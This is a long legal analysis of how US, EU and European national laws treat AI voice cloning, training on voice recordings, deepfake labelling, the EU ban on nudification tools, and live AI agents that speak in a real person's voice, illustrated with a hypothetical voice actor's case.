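The companies' main defence so far is that the plaintiffs can't show what was in the training data. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) quotes Apple's lawyers as saying that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss the cases against them. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, strengthened this defence the same month. It upheld the dismissal of a biometric suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win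 In Biometric Privacy Suit*. A narrator with 200 published audiobooks has more reason than most people to suspect that a speech model learned from some of them, but would still be guessing.

Even if the plaintiffs prove that a company used their recordings, they must also show that it made voiceprints. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can single out one speaker, so a recording alone is not a voiceprint. Much depends on how the developer built the model. If the model has a speaker encoder, the encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and software can compare two lists to judge whether the same person is speaking. Such a list closely resembles a voiceprint. A developer who trained a model only on spectrograms and text could more plausibly argue that it never measured any individual's voice.

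A company could also object that its lists were not attached to names. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that face data which cannot identify a person falls outside BIPA. For voices, this was still in dispute in June 2026, when a California judge refused to end an Illinois woman's suit against Meta. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reported that the question was whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way capable of identifying her. An audiobook usually begins with the narrator's name, so a narrator may find identification easier to prove than someone whose voice a phone picked up.

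In *When a voice becomes data*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Yelovets also considers where the conduct took place. Illinois statutes do not normally apply to conduct outside the state, and a company may have downloaded and processed the recordings in Virginia or Oregon. The plaintiffs all live in Illinois, but that may not be enough for an Illinois statute to apply.

A company can also raise consent as a defence when the speaker uses its service. In September 2026, Meta won the dismissal of a separate voiceprint suit under California law because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). This argument is weaker against the audiobook narrators, at least for recordings that somebody else put online.

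### Clips, faces and the limits of BIPA

BIPA applies whenever a company collects a voiceprint, not only during training, so it could cover the reference clip in zero-shot cloning. If a customer uploads ten seconds of an Illinois narrator's audiobook and the service's encoder turns it into a list of numbers, the service may have collected the narrator's voiceprint without consent.

A proposed class action about face scans, filed in Illinois, may test the idea. It claims that the chatbot Grok unlawfully collects and stores the biometric data of users who upload photographs of their faces for editing, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*. BIPA expressly excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face measurements that software takes from photographs. The narrator's claim would be stronger on consent than that of the Grok plaintiffs,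 who uploaded their own pictures, because the customer who uploaded the narrator's clip had no authority to agree for the narrator.

A voice actor who wins a BIPA suit might not get the model changed, because the act lets a court issue an injunction but its usual remedy is money. The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 case against the photo app Everalbum offers some precedent for going further. The Commission accused Everalbum of deceiving its users and required it to delete face-recognition models developed with their pictures. But that was a settlement with a regulator, and a voice actor can't bring a case on the Commission's behalf.

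Texas also has a biometric law, which only the state attorney general can enforce. Since 1 January 2026, the law has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to train AI models, unless somebody uses the system to identify a particular individual. This exemption will usually cover companies that train general speech models in Texas.

### Who owns a trained model in Arkansas

Arkansas Act 927 of 2025 gives ownership of a trained generative model to the person who provided the training data, if that person acquired the data lawfully and has not agreed otherwise. An employer owns a model that its employees train as part of their jobs. The act also gives the person who prompts a generative tool ownership of the output, unless it infringes existing rights.

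The act probably doesn't give voice actors part ownership of models trained on their recordings. The person who "provides" the data is more naturally the company that collected the recordings and used them for training than the people heard in them. The act also has no method for dividing ownership of a model among thousands of speakers. A developer that acquired its recordings unlawfully may lose the benefit of the act, but ownership doesn't then pass to the speakers.

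The act could help someone who supplies their own recordings to a cloning service. Suppose a singer uploads an hour of her recordings and the service fine-tunes an adapter on them. She provided the data and acquired it lawfully, so she has a good argument that she owns the adapter, unless the service's terms provide otherwise, as they probably will. The act therefore settles disputes between a customer and a supplier about a model they both wanted, but it doesn't require anyone to ask permission before training.

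### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to describe their training data publicly, but it leaves them free to choose the data. Since 1 January 2026, a developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind it, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how many data points they contain;
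- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include material protected by copyright, or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it.

The law covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022. It has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably have to come through California's general law on unfair business practices. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forced the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026.

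In the summary, the developer of a large speech model could report that it used licensed audiobooks and public web recordings, some of them protected by copyright. A narrator would learn that the training data included audiobooks, but not whether theirs were among them. That might help a lawyer draft a more plausible complaint against the developer, but it would not answer the objection that Apple's lawyers raised.

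### Two federal bills about data

The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work. An owner who believed in good faith that this had happened could ask a court clerk for a subpoena, swearing that they wanted the information only to protect their rights. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the owner's works that it had used, or records good enough to identify them with certainty. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

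The bill would not settle whether training is lawful. It would also not directly help most audiobook narrators, because the right to request a subpoena belongs to the copyright owner. A publisher that owns the recordings and has licensed them to the developer has no reason to request one.

The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, also introduced in July 2025, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go much further. It would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted works without express prior consent, and it specifically mentions training generative AI. Personal data includes biometric information and other information that can be linked to an individual, so a recording of an identifiable narrator should qualify even if a publisher owns the copyright.

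The company would owe the greatest of actual damages, three times its profits from the use, and $1,000, and the court could add punitive damages and an injunction. A company could not hide the request for consent in general terms of service or force people into private arbitration. The bill also covers AI output that imitates or substantially derives from a person's data. Of the measures in this section, only this bill would give speakers a direct right over training regardless of where they lived or who owned the recording.

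Its breadth is also the main argument against it. A speech model may learn from hundreds of thousands of people, many of them unnamed in the recordings, and a developer would need to find everyone who could be identified and ask for their consent. Large companies could buy licensed collections or use recordings from customers who had agreed, but researchers and small developers might have to stop using public speech collections. Supporters would answer that using other people's property ordinarily involves such costs, and that developers have avoided them until now only because nobody required them to pay.

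Neither bill has become law. Both went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on introduction, and like the NO FAKES Act, they will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

### What the voice actor could claim for training alone

Suppose someone had trained a speech model on the voice actor's recordings, but nobody had yet offered a copy of the voice or used it in an advertisement.

| Possible claim | What the actor would need | Likely result |
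|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A promise that limits how the publisher may use the recordings | Fails if the contract gave the publisher broad rights |
| Copyright | Ownership of the recordings | Usually a claim for the publisher, and the developer would argue fair use |
| Illinois's biometric act | Proof that the developer used the recordings and took a voiceprint, with enough of a link to Illinois | Undecided |
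| Right of publicity | A use of the voice in trade, advertising or a publication | Probably fails until somebody offers or publishes a replica |
| State laws on replica contracts | A clause that permits a replica | No claim, because these laws only cancel clauses |
| Arkansas Act 927 | To be the person who provided the data | Probably fails |

New York's civil rights law might be the publicity statute most likely to cover training, since it forbids using a voice "for the purposes of trade", and a company that trains a commercial model is arguably doing that. But Oetken relied on the clones that Lovo sold and advertised, and on listeners who recognised them. An actor whose voice is one of thousands used to train a general model has no listeners who can testify to recognising it.

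An Illinois actor who owned the recordings and had a written promise like Lehrman's would have three serious claims. An Oregon actor who recorded the same audiobooks for a publisher that owned them, under a contract giving it broad rights, would probably have none.

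## What do the European Union's rules target?

The European Union has no single law on digital replicas. Its AI Act mostly requires companies to label AI outputs and does not give people a general right to refuse being copied. Data protection law gives people some control over recordings of their voices, including recordings used for training. National laws largely determine whether anyone may publish a replica. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban can cover general-purpose tools.

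The AI Act applies directly in every member state. It divides most duties between providers, who supply an AI system under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. Most of the transparency rules in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Omnibus gave providers of older systems more time to mark those systems' outputs and added the ban on sexual images.

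### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Under Article 50(1), providers must design any AI system that deals directly with people so that those people know it is an AI. The rule exempts some police uses and cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "obvious" narrowly, as leaving almost no doubt. The guidelines do not bind courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

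On a phone call, a spoken disclosure at the start would normally be enough, but a tone or a clause in the terms and conditions would not be enough by itself. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when a caller asks. The guidelines add that an AI agent should disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

Suppose the insurer's agent in the voice actor's case begins, "This is an AI assistant calling for your insurer." That would normally satisfy Article 50(1), which doesn't require the agent to mention the actor or the provider to get the actor's permission. Like some US state rules on chatbots, Article 50(1) protects the people an agent calls from mistaking a machine for a person, but it doesn't protect the person whose voice they hear.

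Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when a system infers their emotions or categorizes them using their biometric data. It would apply here only if the insurer's agent also inferred callers' moods from their voices.

### Marking what a tool produces

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt.

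New systems had to comply from August 2026, while systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December. According to the legal newsletter *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

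A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version in July 2026 (PPC Land, *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*, 2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes its main requirement for providers as "multilayered" marking, which combines several techniques so that the mark doesn't depend on only one. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so a provider can use it to help show compliance. However, such codes do not create a legal presumption of compliance (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

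A mark shows that AI made a recording, but not whose voice the recording copies or whether that person agreed. A service could clone the actor's voice without asking, mark every file correctly and still comply with Article 50(2).

The rule may also miss a fan who uploads a free model file of a singer's voice, because the guidelines exclude free and open-source components, including models, that are not themselves AI systems. Someone who built the file into a working website would be supplying a system and would have to mark its output. The guidelines treat a company as a new provider if it modifies another company's system, for example with new training data, and offers the result under its own name.

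### Labelling deepfakes

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or altered, that closely resembles something that exists, such as a person, place or event, and that someone could mistake for genuine or true. The definition does not require the deployer to intend to deceive anyone.

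The European Outdoor Group (2026), an industry association, noted that the final guidelines widened the draft definition of a deepfake to cover digital replicas and subjects that could plausibly exist. On this reading, a realistic invented person can be a deepfake, although the Act uses the word "existing", which a court might read more strictly. The EU guidelines would put replicas and invented performers under the same label, whereas New York and California regulate them separately.

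In the guidelines' examples, a podcast in the cloned voices of its regular presenters is a deepfake, but a cloned voice for fictional characters in an audiobook is not, as long as nobody is misled about who the narrators are. A publisher could therefore use the actor's cloned voice for a novel without an Article 50(4) label if it was honest about the narration. It would still need a legal right to use the voice, which comes from other laws.

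Article 50(4) applies to professional use. Under the guidelines, it does not cover people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. A fan who posts a free song in a singer's cloned voice would not have to label it, although the same song could be unlawful in Tennessee. Someone who regularly earns money from such songs would be acting professionally.

A business that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer either. If the furniture shop leaves those decisions to an agency, the agency must label the advertisement, but if the shop picks the voice from a menu itself, the shop must label it. This applies even if the shop thinks the voice belongs to nobody, because on the Commission's reading a realistic voice can be a deepfake without being copied from a real person.

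Platforms that only host a deepfake are not deployers. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce the serious risks their services create, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures for doing so.

#### Art and satire

Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work. The guidelines' examples are a film with a replica of a dead actor and a satirical image of a politician. Most product advertisements would probably not qualify, though an evidently fictional one might. A work that is both creative and informative needs the ordinary label.

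The lighter rule still requires disclosure. Article 50(5) requires the information by the time of first exposure, so a notice that appears only in a film's closing credits would probably come too late. Article 50 requires only disclosure, whereas California requires the heirs' consent for many uses of a dead performer's replica in a film.

A label also does not make an unlawful replica lawful. The European Commission states that deployers must still comply with data protection, copyright and national laws protecting a person's image or voice. Under Washington's new right, by contrast, a clear label might defeat a claim. The deployer owes the Article 50(4) label to the audience, and the person copied can still sue under another law.

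### The ban on "nudification" tools

Labels do little to help someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of them. Euronews (2026) reported that before the Omnibus, EU law dealt with deepfakes mainly through privacy and transparency rules. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the law, said legislators saw a "lacuna" and used the Omnibus to fill it.

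The new point (ba) in Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly consented to that material. Point (bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, with narrow exceptions such as lawful criminal investigations.

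Taken alone, those words might ban any image generator that could ever produce a nude. The next paragraph limits what a provider must not supply to two kinds of system:

- a system intended to produce the banned material;
- a system whose design, training, capabilities or features make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and which lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

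The second kind can include a general-purpose tool not designed for abuse. Tennessee's tool clause and the NO FAKES bill mostly don't cover such tools. A Tennessee court would consider what a tool mainly does, while the EU test also depends on what the tool can readily be made to do and what its provider has done to prevent it.

The Omnibus lists possible safeguards in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. These safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Providers don't have to use every one, but their measures must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report.

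If an image editor blocks the word "undress" but produces a nude of a real person when the user misspells it, the filter alone would probably not be adequate, because a provider could easily foresee the misspelling and the user hasn't modified the system. If somebody instead retrained an openly released model for several days on explicit pictures, the original provider would have a better defence. The law does not define "significant technical modification", so the outcome is less clear if a user adds a small ready-made adapter. The recitals take a provider's release strategy into account, which matters because a company running a website can watch for misuse more easily than one that has released its weights.

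A system intended for intimate images can remain lawful if the people in them consent, but the provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. The tick boxes that some voice-cloning services rely on would be weak evidence, because the customer, not the person copied, ticks them.

For deployers, the ban depends on purpose. Someone who uses a tool to make the banned material breaks the rule even if the tool is lawful, but someone who uses a tool with weak safeguards for ordinary pictures, or gets an explicit image by accident, does not. The AI Act's exclusion for purely personal use limits this part of the ban, so a teenager acting privately may fall outside it and face only criminal or other national law.

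The ban also covers sound. The recitals count a credible depiction of a person's voice as realistic, so a cloned voice in a fake recording of sex could qualify. An audiobook of an erotic novel read by a cloned voice is harder to classify, because it may not present the person whose voice was cloned as taking part in sexual activity. The ban excludes cartoonish pictures, depictions of people who cannot be identified, and edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown.

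Companies that break the European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's notice of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and according to the notice, people can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

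On 3 December, one day into the ban, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but many such sites may have no office in Europe that an authority could visit. The Commission has already asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which lead people to these sites, what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

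### Training data: Article 53 protects works

Article 53 of the AI Act is the main provision on training data for general-purpose AI models. Providers of these models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

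The copyright policy depends on a 2019 EU directive. It allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis, unless the right holder has expressly reserved that use. Reservations for online material should be machine-readable. An AI developer's policy must therefore include a way to find and respect these reservations.

This may give an audiobook publisher some control over training, but it gives the narrator much less. EU law grants performers rights in recordings of their performances, which American copyright law mostly does not, but publishers usually take over those rights by contract. Even a narrator who kept them could object only to copying the recorded performance, not to a new recording in a similar voice.

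The Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary asks for the main public datasets, a general description of licensed and user data, and a list of the most heavily scraped web domains, normally the top 10% by amount of content. A narrator might find an audiobook website on the list but would not find their own name. As with California's disclosure law, the summary could support their suspicion that their recordings were used for training, but would not prove it.

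Many voice model developers may not have these duties, because the duties apply only to general-purpose models, which must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on such models treat a model that only transcribes speech as too narrow, and by the same reasoning a model that only reads text aloud would probably be too narrow. A large model that converses, writes and speaks would qualify. The company with the best imitation of the actor's voice might therefore have no duty to publish a summary, while a chatbot company that used a few of the actor's recordings would have to publish one.

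### When a voice is personal or biometric data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A recording of a known narrator is personal data, no matter who owns the recording, and so is a photograph of a recognisable face. Collecting, storing, training on or publishing such data is "processing", and the organisation in charge needs a legal basis for it.

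Under the GDPR, biometric data is personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. A voice recording alone does not qualify, as with voiceprints in Illinois, but the list of numbers that a speaker encoder calculates from it could.

Stricter rules, which often require explicit consent, apply only when an organisation processes biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A cloning service measures a voice to imitate it, not to find out who is speaking. Read literally, the stricter rules would often not cover cloning, though a regulator could argue that measurements that single out one speaker inevitably identify that speaker. Illinois's biometric act does not require that purpose, so it may cover more cloning.

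As a safeguard, the Turkish system compares a live reading with the uploaded recordings before fine-tuning. This check identifies a speaker, so in the EU the company would probably need explicit consent for it. Oddly, a service that never checked whose voice it was copying could more easily claim to be outside the stricter rules.

A developer can process ordinary personal data without consent under "legitimate interests" if the processing is necessary for a lawful aim and people's interests do not outweigh that aim. A person can object, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

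The GDPR also covers the reference clip in zero-shot cloning. If a customer uploads ten seconds of the actor's audiobook to a cloning service, both the customer and the service may need a legal basis, even though nobody trained a model on the actor. A person cloning a relative's voice purely at home is exempt, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that this exemption doesn't cover publishing to the whole internet. The fan with the free song may therefore have duties under the GDPR despite having none under Article 50(4).

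### Can somebody have their voice erased from a model?

A person who consented to the use of their voice can withdraw that consent. They can also ask an organisation to erase their personal data if the organisation has no other legal basis for processing it, processed it unlawfully or must accept their objection to the processing. Deleting a recording from a company's files is fairly simple, but determining whether the trained model also contains personal data is harder.

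The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract the data from it or obtain the data by querying it. Regulators should consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to get the data. The Board rejected the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because it stores parameters instead of recordings.

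The Board gave the example of a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that person. Such a model cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to produce information about that person. The singer whose voice a fan has turned into a model file could therefore ask for the file to be deleted as well as the recordings.

A general speech model trained on thousands of people is harder to classify. If typing the narrator's name reliably produced their voice, that would be good evidence that the model contains personal data. If the model could copy the voice only from a reference clip, the copy would be very little evidence, because the model can also copy people who weren't in its training data. The narrator would then need other evidence, such as a test showing that the model repeats passages from the original recordings.

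The Board also considered what should happen if a developer trained a model unlawfully. Regulators can fine the developer, order it to correct the problem or, where proportionate, order it to erase the unlawfully used data or the whole model. If the model still contains personal data, another company should check how the developer obtained the data before using it. But if the model has genuinely become anonymous, the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful under the GDPR.

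Under the GDPR, regulators can order a developer to delete or retrain a model, a power that almost no US replica law provides. They would probably do so more readily for an adapter trained on a single voice than for a general model that cost millions to train. Deleting a general model because of one narrator might be disproportionate, and retraining it without that narrator's recordings would not stop anyone from cloning the voice from a clip.

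### National laws on publishing a replica

In July 2025, the Danish government published for consultation a draft amendment to the Copyright Act that would create a right closer to those in the American statutes. The draft would require a person's consent before anyone could make a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their characteristics, such as their face or voice, available to the public. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death. A separate provision would protect performers against digital imitations of their performances.

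The draft general right has exceptions for caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, and criticism of the powerful or of society. These exceptions do not apply to imitations that are misinformation and could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. The right requires neither a sale nor deception, so it would cover the free song in a singer's voice even if the song were labelled "AI voice". It would not cover training a model or offering a general cloning tool. These are the terms of the 2025 draft, which the government planned to bring into force on 31 March 2026, and the law in force may differ.

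Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service can lose its liability protection if it learns of illegal content and does not act quickly. If a country makes unauthorised replicas unlawful, a complaint from the person copied can therefore give the platform a reason to take the replica down, even without a separate takedown system like the one in the NO FAKES bill.

Italy created a criminal offence through Law 132 of 2025, which took effect on 10 October that year and added Article 612-quater to the penal code. The article punishes anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that are likely to mislead people about whether they are genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but there are exceptions, including when the victim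 is a public authority targeted because of its functions.

The Italian offence is narrower than the Danish draft because it requires harm and a copy that could deceive. A clearly labelled song in a cloned voice would probably not mislead anyone. France has a similar limit. Since a 2024 amendment, its penal code has covered AI-generated images and speech of a person published without consent, unless the content is obviously AI-generated or the publisher expressly says so. Publishing such content online carries a maximum of two years in prison and a €45,000 fine. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, proposed a deepfake offence in July 2024.

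Existing law can already protect voices in some countries. In August 2025, a Berlin court ordered the operator of a YouTube channel to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, for using an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The court relied on the general right of personality, which protects people's control over their identity in German law. Lehmann did not need to prove that anyone had trained a model on his recordings.

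### The voice actor's case in Europe

The rules compare as follows under the four questions about conduct, defendant, knowledge and remedy.

| Rule | Layer | What triggers it | Who must comply | Must they know or intend? | What enforcement can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Deployed agent | Supplying a system that talks to people | Provider | No | Whether callers learn that it is an AI |
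| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Tool and output | Supplying a system that generates content | Provider | No | Whether files carry a mark |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Output | Making a deepfake in the course of work | Deployer | No intent to deceive needed | Whether the audience sees or hears a label |
| Ban on intimate images | Tool and its use | Supplying an unsafe system, or using one to make the material | Provider and deployer | Foreseeable result for providers, purpose for deployers | Whether the system stays on the market |
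| AI Act, Article 53 | Training data | Supplying a general-purpose model | Provider | No | The copyright policy and public summary |
| GDPR | All four | Processing data about a living person | Whoever decides why and how | No | The recordings, the replica and sometimes the model |
| Danish draft | Output | Publishing a realistic imitation | Publisher | No knowledge condition in the draft right | Whether the copy stays public |
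| Italian offence | Output | Spreading a misleading fake that causes harm | Whoever spreads it | Intent | The offender's punishment |

If the voice actor lived in Berlin and all the companies operated in the EU, the actor could object under the GDPR when the recordings entered the training set. The developer would probably rely on legitimate interests, and the actor could argue that a narrator whose contract doesn't mention AI would not expect this use. Article 53 would help only if the model were general-purpose, and even then it would mostly help the publisher.

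The service that sells the voice under an invented name must mark its output. If it made the voice by fine-tuning on the actor's recordings, the actor has a strong argument, based on the Board's opinion, that the adapter is personal data and that the service needs a legal basis to keep it. The invented name would make little difference if the service or its listeners could still identify the actor.

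The advertisement would probably need a label. The actor could also sue the furniture shop in a German court for using the voice without permission, as Lehmann did. The shop might owe less if it believed the voice belonged to nobody, but German courts can order someone to stop infringing a personality right even if they are not at fault.

The telephone agent would have to disclose that it was an AI, but Article 50(1) does not require the provider or the insurer to tell the person whose voice the agent uses. The actor could use the GDPR or German personality law against the insurer, but would first have to find out about the calls.

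## Is a live agent that speaks as a real person covered?

Replica laws only partly cover live agents, because legislators wrote most of them for published recordings and videos. It is unclear whether a conversation with one listener is public enough for the NO FAKES bill, and Illinois's publication rule requires a fixed recording. New York's century-old civil rights law fits a talking agent better, because it forbids using a living person's name or voice in trade and doesn't mention recordings. The federal rules on automated calls protect the person who answers, not the person whose voice the agent imitates.

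### Does a telephone call contain a replica?

In S. 4591, the U.S. Senate text of the NO FAKES Act, a digital replica must be "embodied in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work" or "transmission". "Transmission" matters most for agents because an unrecorded call is not a sound recording under copyright law, which requires the sounds to be fixed, meaning stored for more than a moment. The bill does not define "transmission", but copyright law treats sounds as transmitted when people receive them beyond the place they came from, as they do in a telephone call. The insurer's agent in the voice actor's case therefore probably produces a replica whether or not the insurer keeps the audio.

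The word "transmission" does not cover every live voice. A talking robot in a shop that runs its speech model on its own chip transmits nothing beyond the room, and if it stores nothing, it makes no recording either. The bill also covers altered versions of real performances, but only those in recordings, images and audiovisual works. If a call centre uses software to change a worker's voice while she speaks to customers, she would probably have no claim however drastic the change, because she really is speaking and the altered call is not on that list.

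Illinois's publication rule fits live agents less well, because Illinois defines a replica as something "fixed in a sound recording or audiovisual work". In 2008 a federal appeals court held that video kept in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds was not fixed for copyright purposes. By that reasoning, an agent that discards its speech as it plays makes no replica under Illinois law. The rule also requires distribution to the "general public", and although many companies record their calls, they don't distribute the recordings to the public.

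Tennessee's definition of a voice, "a sound in a medium", is easier to apply to a phone call. Washington's covers an audio recording "transmitted in real-time", which is an odd way to describe live speech, but a court would probably read it to include a call. However, Washington's right covers only uses in goods, advertising and fund-raising, so an agent that calls to sell insurance could infringe it, but one that calls about a burst pipe probably would not.

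### Is a private conversation public?

S. 4591 imposes liability for the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica, or for otherwise making it available to the public. A call normally has one listener, so the insurer would argue that the replica is not public, because it is the sentence the customer hears and nobody else could have heard it. The actor would argue that the replica is the voice, which the insurer has made available to any customer who calls.

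The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo sent each subscriber a separate stream of broadcast television from that subscriber's own copy, and argued that every stream was private. The Court held, six to three, that Aereo performed the programmes publicly because it sent them to many people who had no connection with one another. The insurer's customers are also strangers to one another, but each hears the voice say different things, whereas Aereo's subscribers could watch the same programme. I still think the actor has the better argument, because the bill defines a replica as a representation of a voice and does not mention the words spoken.

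That argument would not help against a fraudster who clones a daughter's voice and calls her mother once. The call is a transmission, but it goes to one chosen person. Blackburn has promoted the bill as a way to stop scams, yet the daughter might have no claim under it.

Tennessee's publication clause also uses the words "to the public". Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk* points out that the clause is not limited to performances or particular contexts, so it could cover ordinary conversation if the audience is wide enough. The state's advertising clause instead covers uses "directed to any person other than such individual", so a sales call to one customer is enough.

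Even if a call counts as public, it is unclear how much the insurer would owe for a violation. The NO FAKES bill would make most companies liable for $25,000 "per work". If all the insurer's calls are one work, it would owe $25,000 for 10,000 calls. If each call is a work, it would owe $250 million. If a conversation isn't a work, the actor would recover only actual losses and the insurer's profits.

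### Why a fingerprint cannot stop an agent

Under the bill, some sites must remove later uploads that match the fingerprint of a file they have already taken down. Suppose a customer posts a recording of the insurer's agent reading out a claim number, and the actor has it removed. The next caller hears a different number, so the audio and its fingerprint are different. Even if the agent repeated a sentence word for word, most speech models would vary the timing and intonation. In any case, the call would not pass through the site that holds the fingerprint.

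Software can compare voices instead of files, as MiniMax did when it scored its clones. But a voice comparison would not count as a fingerprint under the bill, because it links different pieces of material and a fingerprint must identify only one.

A notice against the agent would be more effective than notices against individual things it says. The bill allows notices against products and services that meet one of its tool tests. If a website offered conversations in a famous singer's cloned voice, its host would have to take down the whole agent after a valid notice. The duty to look for later matches covers only replicas, so the singer would have to send another notice if somebody uploaded the agent elsewhere.

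The insurer's agent would probably not meet the tool tests, because the insurer designed it to discuss insurance. The actor would need an injunction, which the bill also allows. An order to stop using the voice would cover future calls, and nobody would have to match one call with another.

### Agents with a name but no voice

In August 2025 the writing app Grammarly introduced Expert Review, a feature for paying subscribers. When a subscriber uploaded a draft, the app attached comments such as "Sharpen the opening" to particular passages under the names of well-known writers and other experts, including Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner on 11 March 2026, two days after a news article revealed that the feature was using her name. According to her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the app displayed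 "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" beside a short biography and described its detailed suggestions as "inspired" by the named expert.

Grammarly has withdrawn the feature, which named some people who were dead, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the judge as John Koeltl of the federal court in New York, who does not appear to have ruled on the claims.

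Expert Review didn't copy voices or faces, so it would fall outside the NO FAKES bill. Tennessee's publication and tool clauses also leave out names, though its advertising clause includes them. Angwin relies on older law. Section 50 of New York's civil rights law protects names as well as voices. California's judge-made right requires her to show that the company used her identity to its advantage without her consent and injured her. Neither requires a realistic copy or a recording.

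Grammarly could argue that it was only giving credit. A magazine can sell an issue with an article about how Angwin works and name her throughout, because New York courts do not treat reporting on matters of public interest as trade. But such an article is about Angwin, while Expert Review was about the subscriber's draft and her name helped to sell the advice. She also alleges that she never gave the advice and may disagree with it, and that a user who followed it and got a bad grade might blame her.

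She would have no publicity claim if Grammarly had offered the same tips, drawn from the same articles, without naming anyone. The lawyer Schneider (2026) warned in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that the risk extends to any business that uses AI in marketing or customer service. Even a company that licensed all its training data could lose such a case for using someone's name.

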